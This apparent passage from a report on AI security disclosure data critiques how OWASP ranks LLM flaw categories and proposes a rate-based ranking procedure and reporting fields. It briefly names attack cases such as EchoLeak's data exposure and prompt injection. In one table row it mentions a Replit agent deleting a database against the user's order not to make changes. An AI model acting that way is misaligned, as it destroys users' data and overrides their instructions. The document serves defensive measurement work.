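8. What happened to duplicates? If the publisher gives the overlap between independent teams, try a capture-recapture estimate, and treat it as too low if the teams used similar methods.
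9. Who could submit a report? Identity checks, track-record requirements and automatic closing can all improve the valid share without any change in the research.
10. Which flaws do current tools find easily? Compare the category with others that the same tools find about as well before concluding that products have changed.

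## Using disclosure data to rank categories in a taxonomy

Security teams often use OWASP's lists to decide what to fix first. OWASP ranks its Top 10 for web applications mainly on test results and its Top 10 for LLM applications mainly on a vote. The web list can draw on test results because many companies share data in a common format, which hasn't yet happened for AI products.

### How OWASP ranks web flaws

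*The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (OWASP, 2025) uses results for more than 2.8 million applications, contributed by testing companies and others, including the bounty platform Bugcrowd. OWASP asked contributors how many applications they had tested each year since 2021 and how many had at least one instance of each CWE, so an application with 4,000 instances of a flaw counts the same as one with four. Automated tools list every instance, while people who test by hand usually list a flaw once, so a count of instances would partly measure the testing method.

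OWASP then grouped 248 CWEs into ten categories. On average, 3.73% of applications had a flaw in the top category, broken access control. Security misconfiguration ranks second with 3.00%, and cryptographic failures rank fourth even though their rate was the highest of the three, 3.80%.

The order differs from the rates partly because OWASP also considers severity. It averages the exploitability and impact scores of about 175,000 CVE records, grouped by CWE, but the method page doesn't give a formula for combining severity with the rates. Impact scores average almost 1.5 points higher under version 3 of CVSS than under version 2, so OWASP has to blend the two. It left out version 4 because that version no longer provides separate exploitability and impact scores.

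The data determine only eight of the ten categories. Practitioners choose the other two in a survey, because it can take years to develop a reliable test for a new weakness and run it on many applications. Security logging and alerting failures were included this way, and OWASP expects the data will always understate them. Software supply chain failures rank third even though they have the fewest occurrences of any category. They have the highest average severity scores, and survey respondents overwhelmingly voted them a top concern.

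### How OWASP ranks LLM flaws

OWASP (2024) described a much less formal process for the 2025 LLM list, with brainstorming sessions, voting and practitioner feedback. The 2026 edition was the first to use incident data in the ranking. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a blog post by a security company, the vote carries three quarters of the weight and the incident data one quarter. OWASP collected 7,714 records, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify.

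The practitioner vote and the incident data agreed on sensitive information disclosure, which stayed second, and broadly agreed on excessive agency, which rose from sixth to third. They differed most on misinformation, which ranked near the bottom in the vote and near the top in the incident data. Because the data carried only a quarter of the weight, misinformation rose just two places, to seventh.

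Prompt injection kept first place even though it wouldn't have made the top ten on incidents alone. Averaging the two rankings, with 75% of the weight on the vote and 25% on the incident data, can't explain that. Sensitive information disclosure was apparently second in both, so it would score 2. Prompt injection was first in the vote but eleventh at best in the data, so it would score at least 3.5 (0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11) and rank below sensitive information disclosure. Either OWASP used a more detailed measure than ranks, such as each category's share of the vote, or its editors overrode the result.

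OWASP attributes the low incident count for prompt injection to companies' defences, but largely accepts the high count for misinformation as it stands. Both judgments may be right, but a rule for discounting incident counts would be more convincing if OWASP had set it before seeing which categories would benefit.

The incident ranking also implies that the list omits at least one type of failure with more recorded incidents than prompt injection. If prompt injection came eleventh or lower, at least ten categories had more incidents, but the list has only nine categories besides prompt injection.

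A bigger problem is where the records came from. ReversingLabs, another security company, reports that OWASP combined public vulnerability databases with a database of harms caused by AI. A vulnerability database contains almost no false answers, and a harm database contains few flaws that a company fixed before anyone used them. (OWASP calls all of these records "incidents", although an entry in a vulnerability database doesn't mean that anyone was harmed.)

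When categories are ranked by number of records, the share of records from each database can determine the order. Suppose a vulnerability database supplies 800 records, including 80 about prompt injection and none about misinformation, and a harm database supplies 200, including 80 about misinformation and none about prompt injection. The two categories tie. If the harm database supplies another 200 records in the same proportions, misinformation has twice as many records as prompt injection, even though the products haven't changed.

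### When the list supplies the labels

Bounty reports could be used to check OWASP's vote, but only if people label them independently of OWASP's list, and often they don't. HackerOne's 2025 report sorts AI flaws by an OWASP list, Shifat and colleagues used one to label their advisories, and the FLARE-AI form that Longpre and colleagues designed also takes its flaw types from OWASP. Researchers who have to choose from a fixed list will tend to pick the closest entry, so the number of reports in each category partly depends on which categories the list offers.

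Changing a taxonomy's categories can change the report counts used to rank them. Real Python notes that the 2025 edition of OWASP's list dropped model theft and added system prompt leakage. Suppose a platform updates its category menu to match, and researchers submit the same reports as the year before. The count for model theft would fall to zero, and system prompt leakage would appear for the first time. If OWASP then used those counts to rank its next edition, it would be treating the effects of its own edits as evidence about weaknesses.

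The list can also affect what people look for, because companies use it to plan tests and researchers use it to decide what to learn. The top category may then get more reports, which would seem to confirm its rank.

OWASP's web list avoids much of this problem because contributors label flaws with CWEs, which come from a separate catalogue, and OWASP groups them afterwards. Contributors can also report any CWE. The data covered about 30 CWEs in 2017, almost 400 in 2021 and 589 in 2025, so a short list of options can evidently leave out many types of flaw.

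CWEs aren't enough for AI products because they don't show whether a model was involved. Shifat and colleagues recommend using CWE and OWASP labels together, but that keeps OWASP's categories in the data. A better way to reduce the circularity is to record how each case entered the data, which component needed fixing and which boundary the failure crossed.

| Case | How it was recorded | Component to fix | Boundary crossed |
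|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Private report to Microsoft | Copilot's input filter, link filter and image rule | An employee's private data |
| Port number tool that ran shell commands | GitHub advisory | The code that builds the command | Permission to run commands |
| Replit agent that deleted a database | Public incident report | The agent's permissions | The user's order not to make changes |
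| Chatbot that gives a wrong train time | Usually nowhere | The model, or its source of timetables | None |

Anyone can later map these entries to OWASP categories under any edition. Invicti says the 2026 edition's entry for improper output handling now covers software that automatically fetches outside resources named in a model's output. EchoLeak relied on such a fetch, so it now belongs under both the first and last entries on the list. A reader can see this from the three fields without rereading the case, and can also see that Microsoft had an image rule to fix.

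The fields still require some judgement. Somebody has to write the options for each one, and a railway might dispute the decision that a wrong train time crosses no boundary. But two people can settle a disagreement about a specific fact more easily than one about whether something is "excessive agency".

### A procedure for ranking

Together with the web list's best habits, these fields suggest a way to rank flaws in AI products:

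1. Fix the population. Choose the products and the period, such as assistants that could read outside email during 2026. Rank open-source packages separately.
2. Code each valid report on the three fields. Have two people code a sample independently, and publish how often they agreed.
3. Calculate a rate. Divide the number of products with at least one flaw of that kind by the number that someone tested for it.
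4. Record severity separately, as a spread of ratings and not an average, and name the scoring system and version.
5. Repeat the ranking with another source. It should involve different researchers and different people doing the labelling, or it isn't much of a check.
6. Publish a range of ranks for each category. Rank the categories again under each reasonable definition and within the margin of error, then give the highest and lowest places. Where there are no data, write "unknown" and not zero.

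The third step can change the ranking. Suppose researchers test 300 assistants for indirect prompt injection and find it in 45, but test only 50 for model theft and find it in 5. Injection has nine times as many findings, but the rates are 15% and 10%. With so few tests for model theft, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 21%. Either flaw could therefore be more common, and each should get a rank range of 1–2.

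Operators of bounty programmes rarely know how many products researchers tested for a given flaw, because a researcher who finds nothing has no reason to submit a report. Penetration tests are a better source for this count, since the customer pays for a report even if the testers find nothing. Bounty data are more useful for showing which flaws people can find without a contract or inside knowledge.

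### Five categories, ranked as far as the evidence allows

The table applies this procedure to five categories, using figures published by companies and researchers. The HackerOne column gives growth rates because no counts are available.

| Category | Package advisories, out of 100 (Shifat and colleagues) | HackerOne valid reports | OWASP's 2026 incident records | Highest rating in Microsoft's AI severity table | Share of tested products affected |
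|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 18 | Up 540% in one year | Outside the top ten | Critical | Unknown |
| System prompt leakage | 0 | Up 557% in two years | Unknown | Not a vulnerability | Unknown |
| Misinformation | 0 | Up 455% in two years | Near the top | No rating | Unknown |
| Supply chain | 44 | Unknown | Unknown | Not listed | Unknown |
| Model theft | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Critical | Unknown |

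The last column, which matters most for a ranking, is unknown for all five. HackerOne's growth rates can't rank the categories either. Only the advisories and incident records give any information about the order of the categories. They cover different populations, so each needs its own ranking.

Among the package advisories, supply chain ranks first and prompt injection second, but supply chain would rank behind prompt injection under the OpenClaw study's narrower definition of supply chain. No advisories fall under system prompt leakage or misinformation.

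We can't tell where model theft ranks, because the 2025 list has no such category and Shifat and colleagues' annotators had no label for it. It's probably rare in this population, since an open-source package has no secret model of its own to steal. But a flaw in a package that runs models could let an attacker copy a user's confidential model, and an annotator would presumably have filed that under sensitive information disclosure. Every other category might therefore rank one place lower than its count suggests.

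| Category | Possible rank in package advisories | Possible rank in incident records | Order in OWASP's 2026 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1–3 | 2–5 | 1 |
| Supply chain | 1–3 | 1–5 | 2 |
| Misinformation | 3–5 | 1–4 | 3 |
| System prompt leakage | 3–5 | 1–5 | 4 |
| Model theft | 1–5 | 1–5 | Not listed |

(The last column gives the order among these five categories only. It counts hidden context exposure, the wider 2026 entry, as system prompt leakage.)

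The incident ranges are wide because the published accounts give ranking information for only two of the five categories. Misinformation had more incidents than prompt injection, so misinformation can't be last and prompt injection can't be first. The phrase "near the top" suggests that misinformation is first or second, but that depends on how many records came from the harm database.

OWASP's order fits the package advisories and conflicts with the incident records only in placing prompt injection above misinformation. Even if HackerOne published its bounty counts, they wouldn't show which problem is more common. Piao and colleagues found that vendors are much more likely to accept reports of prompt injection than of false answers, so misinformation could easily be more common and still have far fewer valid reports.

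The evidence therefore supports different priorities for different products. The maintainer of an open-source package can rank prompt injection and flaws in dependencies well above the other three categories, though the evidence is less certain for model theft. A company with a customer-service chatbot can't use the advisories that way, because its product has a system prompt and gives answers that customers rely on. It would learn more from testing its own chatbot for false answers than from any of these rankings.

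### Flaws that are rare, severe or new

The main objection to ranking flaws by frequency is that it neglects rare ones that do enormous damage. Suppose one flaw affects 20% of products and costs each of them $10,000, and another affects 1% and costs each $10 million. The average cost across all products is $2,000 for the common flaw and $100,000 for the rare one. A ranking by frequency would be a bad guide to spending here because it would put the common flaw first.

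Model theft may be an example of a category that is severe but rarely reported. Microsoft rates it Critical when the stolen model is confidential, because the model may be the company's most valuable asset. A developer of confidential models should take theft seriously even if researchers report it only once a year.

New flaws have a similar problem, with low counts because nobody has worked out how to test for them. This is partly why OWASP reserves two places on its web list for the survey. A ranking of AI flaws purely by frequency at the start of 2022 would have left out prompt injection, since the term didn't exist yet.

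A single score for each category, such as frequency multiplied by severity, hides too much of the variation within it. OWASP's web category for injection includes cross-site scripting, which is common, and SQL injection, in which an attacker changes the commands that an application sends to its database. SQL injection is rarer but does more damage, so an average describes neither of them well. System prompt leakage has the same problem, since Invicti says OWASP's wider 2026 category ranges from informational leaks to critical ones.

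It's better to show frequency, severity and strength of evidence separately. Model theft would then have an unknown frequency, a severity of up to Critical and weak evidence. Misinformation would have a high frequency in one set of incident records, no severity rating from Microsoft and evidence that depends heavily on the choice of database. Readers could then see that model theft needs more testing and that misinformation first needs a way to measure the harm.

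This doesn't fully answer the objection, because a team with money for one project still has to choose, and it can't do that from three columns alone. Many readers also want a single list. OWASP (2026) says people downloaded the new LLM edition more than 10,000 times in its first 48 hours, and a table full of ranges and unknowns probably wouldn't have been downloaded as often. OWASP could keep its numbered list and print the range of ranks next to each entry. Readers would then know that misinformation is seventh as a compromise between the votes of people who ranked it near the bottom and data in which it ranks near the top.

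Severity ratings for new flaws are also partly guesswork, but it's still useful to label guesses as guesses. A separate column for strength of evidence makes it harder to present votes as measurements.

### What programmes would need to publish

A company or platform could supply most of the missing evidence with a yearly file containing the following:

- the number of products in scope, the number that received any submission and, if known, the number that someone tested for each kind of flaw
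- the number of researchers who submitted anything, plus the hours worked at live events
- total submissions, divided into valid, duplicate, out of scope, not reproducible, already known and still waiting for triage
- the number of people who independently reported each valid flaw before the company fixed it
- for each valid flaw, the three fields, the severity rating and scoring version, the size of the reward, and the months of the report and the fix
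- the dates of any changes to the scope or rewards

Counts of rejected reports help readers interpret the number of valid ones. If a company publishes only "misinformation: 0 valid reports", readers may think its chatbot is reliable. Adding "400 out of scope" lets them see that the company has received hundreds of complaints and hasn't judged any of them, so the category should be marked "unknown". A large number of reports that nobody could reproduce would instead suggest a problem with the reports or a model whose behaviour varies.

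Companies should also publish the number of duplicate reports for each flaw, not only the yearly total. Fifty duplicates could come from one obvious flaw reported 51 times or from fifty flaws reported twice each. The second pattern would suggest that researchers had found much of what they were able to find, while the first would provide very little evidence about the rest of the product. Publishing the overlap between separate teams' findings would also allow capture-recapture estimates of how many flaws remain unfound.

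Companies can do all of this without publishing a working attack. A file like this could describe EchoLeak in one line as a flaw in Copilot's filters and image rule that exposed private data, and leave out the attack email.

### FLARE-AI

Longpre and colleagues have built FLARE-AI, a reporting system that could produce some of these data in a standard form. A person reporting a flaw first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the flaw involves such material, FLARE-AI refers the person to the proper authorities and does not accept a report. The other two answers determine which questions come next.

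A report can have up to 30 fields, but only six are compulsory. This is a compromise between researchers, who wanted a short form, and the companies receiving the reports, which wanted detail. Existing forms range from 7 fields for OpenAI's on Bugcrowd to 53 for one run by MITRE, which maintains the CWE catalogue. The researcher can then download the report as a file that other software can read, or send it to any of dozens of developers, agencies and databases at once.

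This would help with several problems that make disclosure data hard to use. A researcher whose trick works on five companies' models could report it to all five at once. The form asks for the model and version, which triagers need, and it accepts every kind of flaw, including ones that bounty programmes refuse. Each report can also carry its own identifier, so someone comparing the companies' data could recognise copies of the same report.

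If companies ignore those identifiers, however, FLARE-AI could make the statistics worse. A researcher could report a flaw to five companies with one click, so a flaw that now counts once may count five times. Reports of flaws that affect many models would jump in the year that FLARE-AI became popular, even if the models had not changed. Some researchers also warned that the system could fill up with near-identical reports whose prompts differ by a few words, and suggested using software to detect them.

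FLARE-AI also wouldn't solve the circularity problem in its current form, because its flaw categories come from OWASP. Its code is open, so a company could replace the categories. The affected component is harder to record, because someone outside a company often can't tell whether the training data, the system prompt or something else caused a failure. Researchers raised this with Longpre and colleagues. The company should record the component after fixing the flaw, when it knows what it changed.

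FLARE-AI doesn't store reports centrally, so it can't produce totals either. Longpre and colleagues have a good reason for this, since a collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers. But the recipients of the reports still decide whether outsiders see any figures. Several organisations have committed to connecting their systems to FLARE-AI, but that commitment doesn't cover publishing what they receive.

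There is still little evidence that FLARE-AI works. Longpre and colleagues showed prototypes to the experts they consulted, and some security researchers used them to report real flaws they had found earlier. This led to sensible changes, such as an "unknown" option for people who can't identify the model. The team hasn't yet measured whether the system leads to more reports, faster triage or better coordination. Most of the organisations consulted were in North America and Europe, so it may suit researchers there better than elsewhere.

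### Why companies keep the data private

Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers publish the reports they receive, and suggest that competition discourages sharing. They also acknowledge that collecting information about flaws in one place can help attackers, which is a strong reason to keep a flaw secret until it is fixed.

The risk of helping attackers is a much weaker reason to withhold yearly totals than to withhold details of individual flaws. HackerOne already publishes exact counts for older types of flaw such as cross-site scripting, and it's hard to see how an attacker would use those numbers. Small counts need more care. If a company reported a single unfixed flaw in its assistant's calendar feature, attackers would know where to look. The company could leave out flaws until it has fixed them, or combine very small categories.

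Competition is probably the harder obstacle. If one company publishes 200 valid reports of prompt injection and its rival publishes nothing, customers may conclude that the first company's product is worse, when that company may only have paid more people to attack it. Publishing the number of researchers and products would give careful readers the context, but headline writers would still use the total of 200 reports.

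Companies could reduce that risk by publishing on the same day in the same format, so that none has to go first. Platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd could more easily combine reports from all their customers and publish the number of total reports, rejections and duplicates for each kind of AI flaw. They could do this without naming anyone and leave out any category in which all the reports come from one or two companies.
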